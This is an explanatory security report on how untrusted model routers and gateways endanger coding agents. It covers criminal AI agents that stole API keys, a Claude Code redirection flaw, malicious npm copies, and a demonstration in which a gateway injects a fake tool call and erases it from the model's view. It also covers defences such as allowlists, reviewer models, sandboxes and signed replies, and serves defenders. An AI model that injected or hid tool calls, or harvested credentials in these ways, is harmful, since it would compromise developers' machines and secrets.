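Amazon learned about the searches through decoy servers. From 3 October to 5 November, some of these posed as services for running language models, and the criminals' agents used them as if they were genuine. According to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), each request contained the agent's instructions, a history of the tools it had used and notes on what it had found. Like a developer who picks an unknown router, the criminals had sent their agents' entire working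 memory to a server that belonged to someone else.

The records covered work against hundreds of targets. The agents looked for gateways through sources such as internet scanning services, public code and Telegram channels. They got in through unfinished installations, management pages with no login, default passwords and known software flaws. They tested each key they found and added the working ones to a pool. Amazon says the operation used the stolen keys to pay for the model gateway that powered further searches, so it could grow at its victims' expense.

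The agents also graded their finds. A lead alone was level 1, a working key was level 2, and level 3 required something of measurable value, such as readable data or a balance to spend. The agents gave low priority to keys that had been public for more than 30 days, presumably because other thieves would have used them or the owners would have cancelled them. Newly leaked keys are therefore the most attractive, so owners have little time to react.

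Amazon's list of targets includes One API, New API and Sub2API as well as LiteLLM. These programs matter to relay customers because many relays run on them, and an attacker may take control of a relay even if its operator is honest. One attack method bypassed the login in One API and related programs. Digital Matters, citing The Hacker News, adds that no one had named a version that fixed the flaw.

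The evidence is limited because, as Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out, it comes from decoys rather than from an investigation at a victim's premises. The "hundreds of targets" come from the criminals' own working records, and a listed target has not necessarily lost anything. The records are good evidence of what the attackers wanted and how they worked, and they show that the attackers were looking for keys rather than trying to alter replies.

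Digital Matters recommends that owners either make a gateway unreachable from the open internet or require a login for everything on it, and that they replace all default passwords. An owner whose gateway was ever reachable with weak settings should also replace the provider keys it uses. Developers who use the gateway can't take these steps themselves, and often can't find out whether the owner has taken them.

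### A project that redirected Claude Code

A developer who connects directly to a provider uses no gateway, but the agent still needs the provider's address. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed that a malicious project could change that address in Claude Code. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-21852 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file in the project's folder, so that a team can share the same configuration. One of those settings was the address for requests to the model. When a developer opened an unfamiliar project, Claude Code displayed a prompt asking whether to trust it, but sent several requests before the developer could answer. If the project's settings named an attacker's server, these requests went there, along with the developer's API key in plaintext.

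Suppose the developer with the failing test downloads someone else's project to see how it handles the same problem. Before the patch, starting Claude Code in that folder could have exposed the key without the developer approving a command, installing anything or choosing a router.

The first requests in the researchers' test contained file names and recent descriptions of code changes. The developer's API key was much more useful to a thief, who could use it to run up charges and to read, add and delete files that the developer's colleagues had stored in a shared Anthropic workspace. Anthropic did not allow users to download files they had uploaded, but the researchers got around this by having Claude make a copy.

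Donenfeld and Vanunu suggest that an attacker might spread such a settings file by including it in a proposed improvement to a popular project, publishing a useful-looking project that contains it, or adding it to a company's internal code from an employee's stolen account. Reviewers tend to check such files less carefully than program code.

Researchers at Check Point demonstrated this flaw and describe no criminal use of it. Check Point sells security products, but Anthropic's response supports the finding. The researchers reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 28 December and published a CVE entry on 21 January 2026. Check Point released the details on 25 February.

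Since the fix, Claude Code sends no requests until the user agrees to trust the project, which protects people who refuse. As Donenfeld and Vanunu describe the fix, a project can still set the address that Claude Code contacts. A developer who agrees without looking at the settings may therefore still be at risk.

### Copies of Claude Code on a public registry

Claude Code's source code leaked on 31 March 2026, and modified copies soon appeared on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Xygeni's *FauxCode* reports that packages from two publishers worked as normal coding agents but sent their users' traffic through outside servers. The post is undated, but the latest package it describes appeared on 3 May. Xygeni sells tools for detecting malicious packages.

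The evidence is stronger against one of the two publishers, which released a package called heibai on 1 April. The package asked for the user's phone number and password and sent them to what Xygeni identifies as a phishing site. It also changed settings on the computer so that Claude Code and other programs that read the same settings sent their requests to an outside server. Reinstalling the agent did not undo the change.

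An unauthorised relay might distribute a similar program, since it also needs its customers to log in and their agents to use its address. Xygeni doesn't show what the server did with the requests it received. Even if the program only served such a relay, a person who wanted just a copy of Claude Code would have had their requests, and those of other programs on the same computer, sent through an unknown router.

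The second publisher's packages, including one called claude-code-best, contain a module that can pass traffic through another server and make the agent accept that server's certificates. Xygeni considers this the more sophisticated part of the campaign, but reports that the module stays inactive and the agent contacts Anthropic as usual unless someone sets an address for the module.

The publisher built these packages from Anthropic's leaked code. Xygeni says that the publisher added the module but shows no comparison with that code, so the module might have been part of the original. Xygeni also names no server that received traffic from the packages. The module's presence is good reason to avoid them, but it doesn't establish that anyone intercepted a request. Xygeni claims in its summary that the packages "silently route" traffic through an attacker's servers, which is more than its evidence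 about this publisher supports.

Xygeni reports no victims. It advises organisations to check developers' computers for model addresses that do not belong to Anthropic or an approved internal gateway. The same check would have found heibai's redirection, whatever its server was for.

### From a hijacked gateway to a developer's machine

The attackers in these cases mostly wanted credentials or computing power. Airia, which sells AI management and security software to businesses, published a demonstration on 30 March 2026 of what else attackers could do with a gateway. Its team built a hostile gateway on LiteLLM and used it to take control of a computer running OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

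In Airia's scenario, the developer sends OpenClaw an ordinary message. The model answers normally, but the gateway holds back the answer and sends OpenClaw a fake tool call instead. OpenClaw runs the call without asking, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer. The gateway then removes the fake call and its result from OpenClaw's next request and delivers the model's answer. The developer sees only this normal reply, and the whole sequence takes less than ten seconds.

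The laboratory studies had not established whether OpenClaw would run an altered tool call, but in Airia's test it did. OpenClaw was configured to run commands without the user's confirmation, so the test doesn't show what would happen in a more cautious setup.

The demonstration is also relevant to whether the model might notice the invented call and warn the user. Fu and colleagues could not test this because their experiment used recorded replies. A gateway that edits requests as well as replies can hide the call from the model, so users shouldn't count on a warning.

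Airia does not report how many trials it ran or how many failed, so its demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how reliably. The demonstration also starts with a gateway that the attacker already controls. Wiz's separate research on LiteLLM covers the earlier step by showing how a stranger could take over a gateway's server. Neither team carried out the whole attack from the open internet to a developer's computer.

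Airia recommends buying gateways from "accountable vendors" rather than relying on a community project such as LiteLLM, but it is not a neutral adviser on that choice. A commercial supplier may respond faster to a break-in and owe its customers compensation, but its gateway still reads and can rewrite the same traffic. The providers where Dragos found intruders were also commercial services.

### Victims and official warnings

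The cases cover most of the steps that an attacker would need, but real attacks account for only some of them.

| Step | Real attack | Researchers' demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control of a gateway's server | The cryptocurrency miner that Darktrace found | Wiz's work on LiteLLM |
| Stealing credentials | The October LiteLLM release, and probably the March ones | The Claude Code flaw |
| Redirecting an agent's traffic | The heibai package, if Xygeni is right about it | The Claude Code flaw |
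| Reaching a developer's machine through an altered reply | None in these reports | Airia's hostile gateway |

None of these reports identifies a person whose computer an attacker accessed through a router's altered reply. The closest evidence from outside a laboratory is the April study's finding that nine routers delivered altered tool calls.

The gap is only mildly reassuring, because altered replies are harder to trace than the other attacks. A stolen Amazon key leaves a trace when a thief tries it, but the victim of an altered reply finds only malware on the computer, with no obvious link to the router. An investigator might reasonably blame a bad download. Companies that find the cause may also choose not to disclose it.

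Case reports are also a poor guide to how often incidents happen, because they cover only those that somebody noticed and chose to publish, and nobody counts the gateways where nothing went wrong. LiteLLM appears in most of these cases, but it is also among the most widely used gateways and the one researchers examine most, so its record doesn't show that a less popular program would be safer. Of these sources, only Wiz's scan gives its findings as a share of a known total, and it measured weak settings rather than break-ins.

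The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), issued the day Amazon published its findings, warns about a tool used in some of the attacks. It reports that criminals had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in many industries. Some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies and a commercial version remain available.

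The FBI links ARTEX to the theft of personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. It also describes a compromise of a cloud backup service that gave attackers a route to more than 2,250 of its customers. These incidents show what the tool can do in real attacks, which Amazon's decoys could not. However, the FBI does not present them as attacks through AI routers.

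The FBI published a second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), on 5 December. It uses "super intelligence" to mean the AI systems that drive such tools. The notice describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, and urges organisations with applications open to the internet to act on its recommendations. This warning applies to anyone who runs a gateway with a public address, but it doesn't help developers judge whether a particular router is safe to use.

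## How users can limit the damage

Users can't control what a router does, but they can send less data through it, block some altered tool calls before they run, restrict what the others can access, and detect problems sooner. In the case of the developer with the failing test, the router could copy the database password from the error message, make the agent run a malicious program, swap a software package, or put a security hole in the fix. Connecting directly to the provider is the only measure that prevents all four attacks by a router.

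### Connecting directly for sensitive work

If the agent connects directly to the provider, no intermediary can read or rewrite the exchange. The user still depends on the provider and its model. They also give up the convenience, low prices and regional access that draw people to routers.

Users can choose different connections for different tasks. A router is least risky when the agent can do little, for example when it answers questions about public documentation or writes throwaway code in an empty environment. A direct connection matters most when the agent can run commands on a computer that holds passwords or customer data, or that can publish software.

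Developers should also check which address their agent connects to, because an administrator can distribute a gateway's address centrally. Anthropic explains that Claude Code then picks it up at startup without any setup by the developer. Anthropic also documents a central setting that organisations can use to make recent versions of Claude Code refuse every address except the approved one. This should stop a malicious project from redirecting the agent, but a modified copy of Claude Code could ignore the setting.

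### Vetting a router and the companies behind it

Test requests can't prove that a router is honest, so a user needs another reason to trust it. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* suggests a known team, a contract, or a jurisdiction where the customer could enforce one, and rejects marketplace reviews as a basis for trust. *The Cost of Proxies* recommends a service with a named company, a privacy policy and security documentation over an anonymous seller. A named company is a sensible choice because it has a reputation to lose and customers can sue it. However, no study has measured how much safer such routers are, and Liu and colleagues tested no established routers.

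Customers should also vet the providers to which a router sends requests. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* points out that the providers behind an aggregator determine who logs and reads a prompt. A customer should find out which companies may receive a request, whether they pass requests on, and how to exclude unwanted ones. Allowing fewer providers reduces the number of places where data could leak, but it also leaves fewer substitutes during an outage.

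OpenRouter can report which providers it tried for a request and which of its own functions, such as text compression, changed the request or reply. This helps a customer notice an unexpected provider or find a non-malicious explanation for a change. However, the router produces the report, so a dishonest router could falsify it.

An organisation that runs its own gateway doesn't have to trust an outside gateway operator, but it has to maintain the software itself. On 1 October 2026 a public database of flaws in Python software added eleven entries for LiteLLM, a gateway program. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, one flaw let anyone with a valid gateway key make the gateway send its provider keys to an address they chose. LiteLLM had released fixes in August, and none of the eleven entries lists version 1.97.0 or later as affected. An organisation that ran an affected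 version and gave gateway keys to people it doesn't fully trust should update LiteLLM and also replace its provider keys.

### Asking a person to approve commands

When work goes through a router, the simplest way to stop an altered tool call is to have a person read it before it runs. Both *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* and *The Cost of Proxies* advise against using auto-approve mode with a router the user doesn't control. Manual approval at least gives the user a chance to refuse the call, which none of the automated permission modes in Fu and colleagues' experiment did.

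In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, only about one in seven testers refused a clearly dangerous command, and refusals became rarer as a session went on. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* calls this approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they approve.

Asking the user for approval less often may therefore work better than asking every time. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's usual setting lets the agent edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but keeps the network off. The agent must ask before it uses the network or edits files elsewhere. A malicious program would need the network to download something or send out stolen files, so the prompt appears when a refusal matters most. The fall in refusals over a session supports this approach only indirectly, because no published test has compared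 frequent and rare prompts when the router is hostile.

Before approving an agent's command, the developer should judge the command itself and ignore the explanation beside it, since the router can rewrite both. Requiring approval does not stop the router from copying passwords, and most reviewers will miss a subtle security hole in a plausible edit.

### Gates that refuse by default

A policy gate is a small program on the user's computer that checks each tool call against fixed rules before the agent runs it. Liu and colleagues built one that allows downloads only from approved websites and installs only approved packages. In their test, it blocked all 500 calls with altered commands and all 500 with swapped packages. Checking websites alone would have missed the swapped packages. The gate also blocked 10 of 1,000 harmless commands, all downloads from mirror sites (official copies) missing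 from the approved list.

The gate earned its perfect score on test calls that the researchers generated with their own scripts, and every malicious call broke one of the gate's two rules. In a further test, they assumed an attacker who knew the rules and used only permitted sites or files already on the computer. That attacker got past the gate every time. The researchers therefore describe the gate as a coarse filter for obvious cases, but also as the strongest control users can deploy now.

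Fu and colleagues tested a similar allowlist against their 400 hand-written attacks, with much worse results. When the router replaced the whole reply with a malicious call, the allowlist stopped 419 of the 1,200 calls (34.9%). It also blocked 231 harmless calls, which made up 35.5% of the 650 calls it blocked.

Across all four levels, the allowlist stopped between 30.8% and 44.1% of malicious calls. This differs from Liu and colleagues' result mainly because the attacks were different. The allowlist checks only website and package names in commands, but 123 of the 400 attacks created or edited a file instead. If all 419 blocked calls were commands, the allowlist stopped about half of the malicious commands and none of the malicious file changes.

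The two error figures aren't comparable either. Liu and colleagues report the share of harmless commands that their gate blocked (1.0%), while Fu and colleagues report the share of blocked calls that were harmless (35.5%). If the agents in the worked case made ten harmless calls per run, or 12,000 in all, blocking 231 of them would be a false-alarm rate of only 1.9%. The real rate is unknown because the published results don't include the total number of harmless calls.

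Even a false-alarm rate of 1.0% would interrupt users about three times in a session of 300 commands. With an honest router, every alarm would be false. Users who tire of these interruptions may add sites to the allowlist until it permits almost anything.

A gate can also fail without the user noticing. In Claude Code, users can attach one through a "hook", a program that runs before each tool call. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* warns that if the hook crashes or takes too long, Claude Code doesn't treat this as a refusal, so the call runs in auto-approve mode. A misspelled file path in the settings turns the gate off altogether. Users should write the gate to refuse anything it can't interpret, and test it with a harmless command that it ought to block.

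### A second model as reviewer

Fixed rules can't determine what a file edit does, but another model may be able to. Fu and colleagues gave a reviewing model a summary of the task, the agent's recent tool calls and the call awaiting approval. The first stage was strongly biased towards blocking the call, and the second checked for legitimate exceptions.

The reviewer had its own connection to the provider's official address, so the router couldn't change its verdict. This separate connection is essential, because the reviewers built into the agents sent their requests through the router and stopped nothing.

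The table shows the share of malicious calls that each defence stopped. The levels run from a bare malicious call (level 1) to a fully blended reply (level 4).

| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Share of blocked calls that were harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 29.7% to 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as reviewer | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21.1% to 25.9% |
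| DeepSeek-V4-Flash as reviewer | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9.0% to 14.3% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code as reviewer | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41.0% to 53.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus as reviewer | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 14.9% to 20.4% |

The reviewers stopped between 39.1% and 64.4% of malicious calls. Qwen3.6-Plus was the best choice overall, since it stopped about half of the malicious calls even at the subtler levels and made fewer mistakes than two of the other three. All four did worse when the router kept part of the genuine reply than when it sent only a malicious call, which suggests that plausible context helps an attack get through. Stronger models are now available and might do better, but nobody appears to have repeated the test with them.

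Part of the shortfall arose because the setup never reviewed calls to edit an existing file, not because the models misjudged them. These calls made up 49 of the 400 attacks, or about 12%. A router would also use an edit to put a security hole in the developer's fix, so this setup gave no protection against that.

A defence that stops half of all attempts won't reliably stop a router that keeps trying. If the router makes three attempts, each with an independent 50% chance of passing, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one gets through. There is the same chance that the defence blocks at least one, so a user who investigates the first strange refusal may discover the router before it does much damage. The researchers didn't test an allowlist and a reviewer together, and the percentages for the two defences can't simply be added because both miss file edits.

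A user who can reach a provider directly for reviews can often connect the agent directly too, which would be safer. A separate reviewer makes the most sense when the user needs the router for a particular model or can't afford to send all the agent's traffic to an official service.

### Screening for unusual calls

Liu and colleagues also tested a statistical screen, which scores each tool call on features such as risky command patterns and how random its text looks. At a setting that wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, it caught 89.0% of ordinary altered calls, 50.0% of swapped packages and 50.9% of attacks that occurred only under certain conditions. A swapped package is hard to catch because the command looks like any other installation.

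At a false alarm rate of 6.7%, a session of 300 harmless calls would produce about 20 false alarms. When the researchers limited the rate to 1%, the screen caught only 43.5% of the ordinary altered calls and almost no swapped packages. They consider the screen useful for deciding which calls a person should check first, but weaker than the gate.

Help Net Security notes that none of these defences can detect whether a call matches the model's output, and Xie and colleagues describe existing user-side defences as evadable. Users are therefore safest assuming that some altered calls will run and limiting what those calls can do.

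### Sandboxes, separate accounts and virtual machines

The operating system or a similar layer enforces a sandbox's limits, so they apply even if no one recognises a malicious command. Sandboxes range from restrictions on individual commands to a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers commands and the programs they start, but the agent's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it. A container or virtual machine encloses the whole agent, which Anthropic recommends for unattended work. It regards a virtual machine as the strongest separation.

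Running the agent in a separate user account on the same computer is simpler. If the developer sets the file permissions properly, the agent can't open the main account's documents or saved passwords. However, programs in both accounts share the operating system's core (the kernel), and a flaw there could let a malicious program get around those permissions. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the same warning about lightweight sandboxes and ordinary containers.

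Claude Code's default sandbox settings may be looser than users expect. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* described a built-in sandbox that let commands write only to the project folder but read almost the whole computer. If the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it. Users can block commands from reading chosen folders and make Claude Code refuse to run commands if the sandbox can't start.

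Blocking an agent's commands from reading a folder doesn't stop its file-reading tool from doing so. The open-source project Apache Magpie therefore restricts both, according to its *Secure agent setup*. OpenAI says Codex can also make chosen files, such as those containing local secrets, unreadable to the agent.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues measured how much harm a sandbox prevents when a router alters a reply. The case for isolation rests on how operating systems enforce access rules, which have a much longer record than agents do. That case is strong for files the agent doesn't need but weak for the project itself, because the agent must be able to change the project to do its work. An altered reply can therefore still damage the code or add a security hole. Some project files also control how the agent behaves the next time it runs, perhaps outside the sandbox. For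 this reason, Anthropic advises that after an unattended session, users review everything the agent could write to.

### Restricting the network

Without network access, a malicious program can't download more software or send stolen files to the attacker. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends allowing outgoing traffic only to approved addresses. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that Codex's cloud version has internet access while it prepares the project, then turns it off by default before the agent starts work. OpenAI also removes stored secrets from that environment before then.

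A filter that permits some websites is weaker than a complete block because an agent can still send data to any permitted site, including large public ones where anyone can open an account. Anthropic notes that its built-in filter checks only the name of the site a program requests and doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic, which leaves ways around it.

Restricting which network addresses an agent can contact leaves a larger gap for router users, because the agent needs the router to work and the list of allowed addresses has to include it. If an altered call makes the agent open a private file, the agent's next request would carry the file's contents to the router, and a network filter would let it through as normal traffic. The only protection is to keep the file where the agent can't open it.

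### Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

As Anthropic points out, isolation doesn't change what the agent sends to the model. Any secret the agent reads therefore still passes through the router. Even a first request can reveal a lot. The security company Security Arsenal describes a researcher's decoy that ended up on lists of free model services and then received a real coding session, including a list of the user's files and the tools the agent could run.

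Developers can start by removing secrets the agent doesn't need. Anthropic lists files that often contain them, including environment files, saved cloud logins and private keys, and suggests copying only the source files the agent needs into its environment.

When an agent has to use a service that requires a password, a small program outside the sandbox can hold the real credential and add it to outgoing requests. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes such an arrangement, in which the agent sees only a placeholder. A router that reads the whole session would then see no credential it could use elsewhere. The router could still alter a call to misuse the service through the same program, for instance to delete records, so the credential should permit only what the task requires.

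Short-lived keys help because thieves need time to use what they steal. In both the largest Dragos case and the October attack on LiteLLM, thieves were testing stolen credentials within hours. A key that expired after an hour could have been worthless by then, though a short lifetime doesn't stop a thief who tests each key as it arrives.

The developer could run the failing test on a database with made-up records and a password that works nowhere else. The error message may still expose the password, but the thief would gain very little.

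### Pinning software packages

A project can pin its dependencies by listing the exact version of each package it uses, usually with a fingerprint of the contents. The installer then rejects any package that doesn't match. This protects routine installations and helps against compromised releases, as it did for LiteLLM's official Docker image in March.

Pinning doesn't verify that a new package is safe. If the model proposes a package and the router changes its name, the developer may pin a malicious one. The router could also alter an agent's edit to the list of pinned packages. The agent should therefore have no permission to change the list, and a person should approve each addition after checking the name against the package's official page.

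Waiting before installing new releases adds some protection. The malicious LiteLLM releases of March and October each stayed on the registry for only a few hours, so a one-day delay would have avoided both. But urgent security fixes also arrive a day late unless someone makes an exception.

### Finding out sooner

These measures won't prevent every loss, but early discovery limits how long a thief can use a key or how far a bad package spreads. Liu and colleagues tested an append-only log, which lets programs add entries but not change earlier ones. It records each request and reply, the router's address, details of the encrypted connection and a fingerprint of the reply. The log doesn't try to detect attacks, but after an incident it shows which sessions went through the router and which credentials they contained.

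The researchers report about 1.26 kilobytes per log entry in synthetic tests. Exchanges in Fu and colleagues' experiment averaged between 18,600 and 78,600 tokens, so a full record of real agent work would take far more space. The log should be stored where the agent can't reach it, because a malicious program could otherwise delete it, and the logging program should remove secrets before saving. Because the log contains only the reply that the router delivered, it can show that the agent ran a strange command but not whether the model or the router wrote it.

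Agents can produce part of this record themselves. Codex can export its approval decisions and the results of its tool calls, but OpenAI leaves this off by default.

Version control, which keeps the history of a project's files, shows the agent's work more directly. OpenAI recommends starting from a clean state, saving often and reviewing the differences afterwards. A developer who expected one corrected line will notice if the package list has also changed. Version control compares only the files it tracks, so it doesn't show programs installed elsewhere on the computer.

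An organisation can also plant its own canary credentials in projects where agents work. An alert from one is a strong reason to investigate, but a lack of alerts is little evidence of safety.

### What the developer could still lose

The table applies each measure alone to the developer with the failing test.

| Measure | Losses that remain |
|---|---|
| Direct connection | None caused by a router; a thief at the provider could still copy the password |
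| Vetted router | All four, if anyone on the path is dishonest or has let in an intruder |
| Approval of each command | The copied password, a well-hidden security hole, and anything the developer approves by mistake |
| Policy gate with two allowlists | The copied password, the security hole, and malicious programs that use only permitted sites and packages |
| Separately connected reviewer | The copied password, the security hole, and roughly half of other altered calls |
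| Virtual machine without personal files | The copied password, the security hole, and damage to anything inside the machine |
| Restricted network | The copied password, the security hole, and damage to local files |
| Temporary password for a practice database | The malicious program, the swapped package and the security hole |
| Pinned packages | The copied password, the malicious program and the security hole |
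| Log and review of changes | All four can happen, but the developer may discover some of them sooner |

The measures work better together. If the developer runs the agent in a virtual machine, gives it only the practice database, blocks new packages and reviews the changes before using them, a malicious program has little to steal and the copied password is of almost no use. The router can still read the source code, and the fix may still contain a security hole that the developer overlooks. A second model with a direct connection could also check the finished changes. But Fu and colleagues' reviewers never examined file edits, so their results don't show how well this would work.

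These remaining losses may be acceptable for a hobby project with nothing secret in it, but they are a good reason for developers to connect directly to the model provider if their source code is confidential or their software protects other people.

### What to do after a suspected exposure

A strange command in the log, an alert from a canary credential, or news of a compromised router is enough reason to act, even before the developer knows who was responsible.

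1. Stop the agent and disconnect the computer from the network. Keep the logs, because they show what the agent sent and ran. Remove the router's address from the settings of every program that uses it. Reinstalling an agent may not do this, as the heibai package showed.
2. Revoke the exposed keys and passwords from a different, clean computer. A malicious program on the first one could capture the replacements. Start with the accounts that can do the most damage, such as cloud services, code repositories and package publishing. If the agent ran an altered command, include every credential stored on the computer, not only those that appeared in the conversation. Move cryptocurrency to a new wallet, since nobody can change the private key of an existing one.
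3. Check for changes. Look for unfamiliar users and keys in cloud accounts, because the attackers Dragos observed tried to add their own. Compare the project and its package list with a copy from before the first session through the router, and warn colleagues and customers who may have installed anything produced since.
4. Rebuild the environment if an altered command may have run. Delete the virtual machine or reinstall the operating system, restore the project from the earlier copy, and download its packages again. Don't bring back old package caches, which may still hold a malicious package.

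Revoking a key means making the old one stop working. Creating a new key or hiding the old one isn't enough, as LiteLLM's October compromise showed.

If the router only copied secrets, the first two steps and a check of the affected accounts are enough, because nothing on the computer has changed. The log can help show this, but a missing log is a reason to assume that the computer was changed. Anthropic advises people who installed the malicious LiteLLM releases to remove the package, replace every credential on the affected systems and follow LiteLLM's own instructions. These steps are less drastic than a full rebuild and may be enough when investigators have identified the malware. After an unknown command from an unknown router, nobody can tell the developer which files to remove, so rebuilding is safer.

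## Ways to prove a reply was not altered

A user's own precautions limit the damage from an altered reply, but they can't show whether the model wrote the tool call that the agent received. Signed responses and attested routers are meant to provide that proof. The provider signs each response cryptographically so that the agent can detect later changes. An attested router processes the text in a protected area of a processor, where the router's operator can't read or change it. Researchers have built working prototypes of both.

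### What a provider would sign

A digital signature uses a private key, which the provider keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. The provider's software computes a short fingerprint of the reply, called a hash, and signs it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the reply. If a router changes the signed text, the check fails, and the router can't make a valid new signature without the private key.

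Liu and colleagues compare the idea to DKIM, a system for signing email. An email passes through servers that neither the sender nor the recipient controls, so the sender's domain signs it and the recipient's server checks the signature against a key the domain publishes. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, their proposed signature would cover the model's name, the tool's name and input, the reason the model stopped, and a random number the agent sent with its request.

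The provider's signature has to cover the tool call because the agent acts on that call. If the provider signed only the prose, a router could change the tool call without invalidating the signature.

The signature also has to tie the tool call to the request. Suppose the developer asked the agent yesterday to delete a folder, and the router kept the provider's signed reply. Today the developer asks the agent to fix a failing test, and the router delivers yesterday's reply instead. The signature is genuine, so the agent can detect the switch only if the signature shows which request the reply answers.

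### How one scheme works

Luo and colleagues built a scheme called sign-c, with a signing program on the provider's side and a checking program beside the agent. For each reply, the signing program signs four values:

b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

Here *s* identifies the session, *t* the turn within it, *q* the request and *c* the tool calls in the reply. *H* is a hash function, and κ converts the text to a standard form before hashing, so that harmless differences in spacing or field order don't change the hash. For a reply, this form contains each tool call's identifier, name and input, in order, and the reason the model stopped.

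The checking program computes the same four values from the request it sent and the reply it received. It passes the tool call to the agent only if the values match and the signature is valid. It also signs each outgoing request, so the provider's side can detect instructions that a router has added.

The scheme does not sign the model's prose, because routers often reformat replies. When the researchers signed the whole reply byte for byte, the check rejected legitimate replies as soon as a router reordered a field. A router can therefore still alter an explanation or a link meant for a person. Agents that run code embedded in ordinary text would need a signature that covers that text too.

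### Results of the tests

In replay tests on the New API gateway, sign-c rejected all 411 altered coding replies and accepted the unaltered originals. The best content filter tested caught only 30% of the altered replies in the larger of the two coding sets. In one case using Claude Code, a router changed one line of a correct fix, which reopened a security hole while every test still passed. The checking program discarded the edit before Claude Code applied it.

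The cryptography predicts that every altered reply will be rejected, so the rate of false alarms is more informative. There were no false alarms on 694 unaltered replies from a general agent benchmark, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be about one in 230.

Signing, checking and optional encryption together added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds the model typically took. The same delay would add 0.3% to the response time of a model that answered in one second.

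The researchers ran the signing program on the router software, not at a provider. They argue that a provider's signing program would do the same work, which is a reasonable assumption for measuring overhead. In real use, the provider would have to hold the private key, because a router with the key could sign replies it had altered.

### Replies that arrive in pieces

Providers usually stream a reply in pieces as the model writes it. They can't sign the complete reply until it is finished, but Xie and colleagues point out that an agent may act on a tool call before then. The checking program would have to hold each tool call until the signature arrived. Luo and colleagues did not test streamed replies that a router had reassembled.

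*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), a draft internet standard published in August, proposes two signatures for a streamed reply. The first arrives before any text and identifies the provider, model and request, so the checking program can refuse a wrong model at once. The second arrives at the end and covers the content. If it never arrives, the program reports an incomplete exchange, because it cannot tell a dropped connection from an attack. *AEX* (2026), a design from March, also aims to expose pieces that a router has added, removed, reordered or cut off.

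Flores's final signature covers only the kinds of streamed data that the provider lists in a published rule. If that list omitted tool calls, a router could alter them without invalidating the signature.

### Routers that make honest changes

A router that converts a reply from Anthropic's format to OpenAI's changes almost every byte around the tool call. This would invalidate the signature in Flores's draft, which covers the exact bytes. Flores accepts this limitation because, if the signature covered the reply's meaning instead, two checking programs might extract that meaning differently and disagree about the same reply. Luo and colleagues do sign the meaning, but they tested only changes in spacing and field order, not conversion between providers' formats. For now, signing would work most reliably with routers that leave each reply in its original format.

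Honest routers also change requests, for instance by adding standing instructions. Under Flores's draft, the checking program reports such a change but doesn't refuse the reply. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also requires the router to prove that its changes were permitted. The router commits in advance to the private material it may add, and an independent auditor approves that material. With each request, the router supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user's messages are intact and that every addition came from the approved material, without revealing the underlying data. Another proof shows that the router chose an eligible model.

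In tests, the provider's signature took 3.84 milliseconds on average, the proof about the changed request took 4.24 seconds, and the proof about the choice of model took 21.92 seconds. The total delay was shorter than the sum of these times, presumably because the router can compute proofs while the model works. The delay was 4.08 seconds per turn (14%) when the router chose a model afresh each time and 0.11 seconds (0.4%) when it kept one model for the whole session. Keeping one model would therefore suit an agent that makes hundreds of requests.

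Yao and colleagues still need the provider to sign every reply, and their router still reads everything.

### Getting the right key to the agent

If the agent fetched the provider's public key through the router, a dishonest router could substitute its own key. It could also remove the signature and claim that the provider doesn't sign replies. The checking program therefore has to know the key, and whether to expect a signature, before any traffic arrives. Luo and colleagues suggest fetching both directly from the provider's website or including them in the checking program's signed installer. A router could then interfere only by withholding replies, which the user would notice.

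This is hardest for the people who depend most on relays. They may be unable to reach the provider's website, and they can't trust an installer from the relay.

In Flores, a registrar publishes a signed list of providers' keys, and each provider publishes a fingerprint of its own keys under its web domain. An attacker would need both the registrar's key and control of the provider's domain to forge that provider's entry. A provider can also declare that it signs every reply, so a missing signature counts as a failure.

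Because Flores's signature includes the model's name, it would also expose a relay that sells one model and supplies another. The relay could either pass on the cheaper model's signature, which names the wrong model, or remove it, and a missing signature counts as a failure if the provider signs every reply. A provider could still sign a false name, so the signature can't prove that the named model did the work, but the customer would have evidence of the false claim.

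### Why signing does not hide secrets

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* notes that a signature does not stop a router from copying secrets, because the router can still read the text.

Luo and colleagues add an optional layer that encrypts the body of each message between the two programs but leaves the model's name readable, so the router can still send the request to the right place. This would hide the developer's database password from the router, but the provider's side would have to decrypt every request. The router also couldn't convert formats, add instructions or reuse stored answers, because it couldn't read the messages.

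### Whether any provider signs replies

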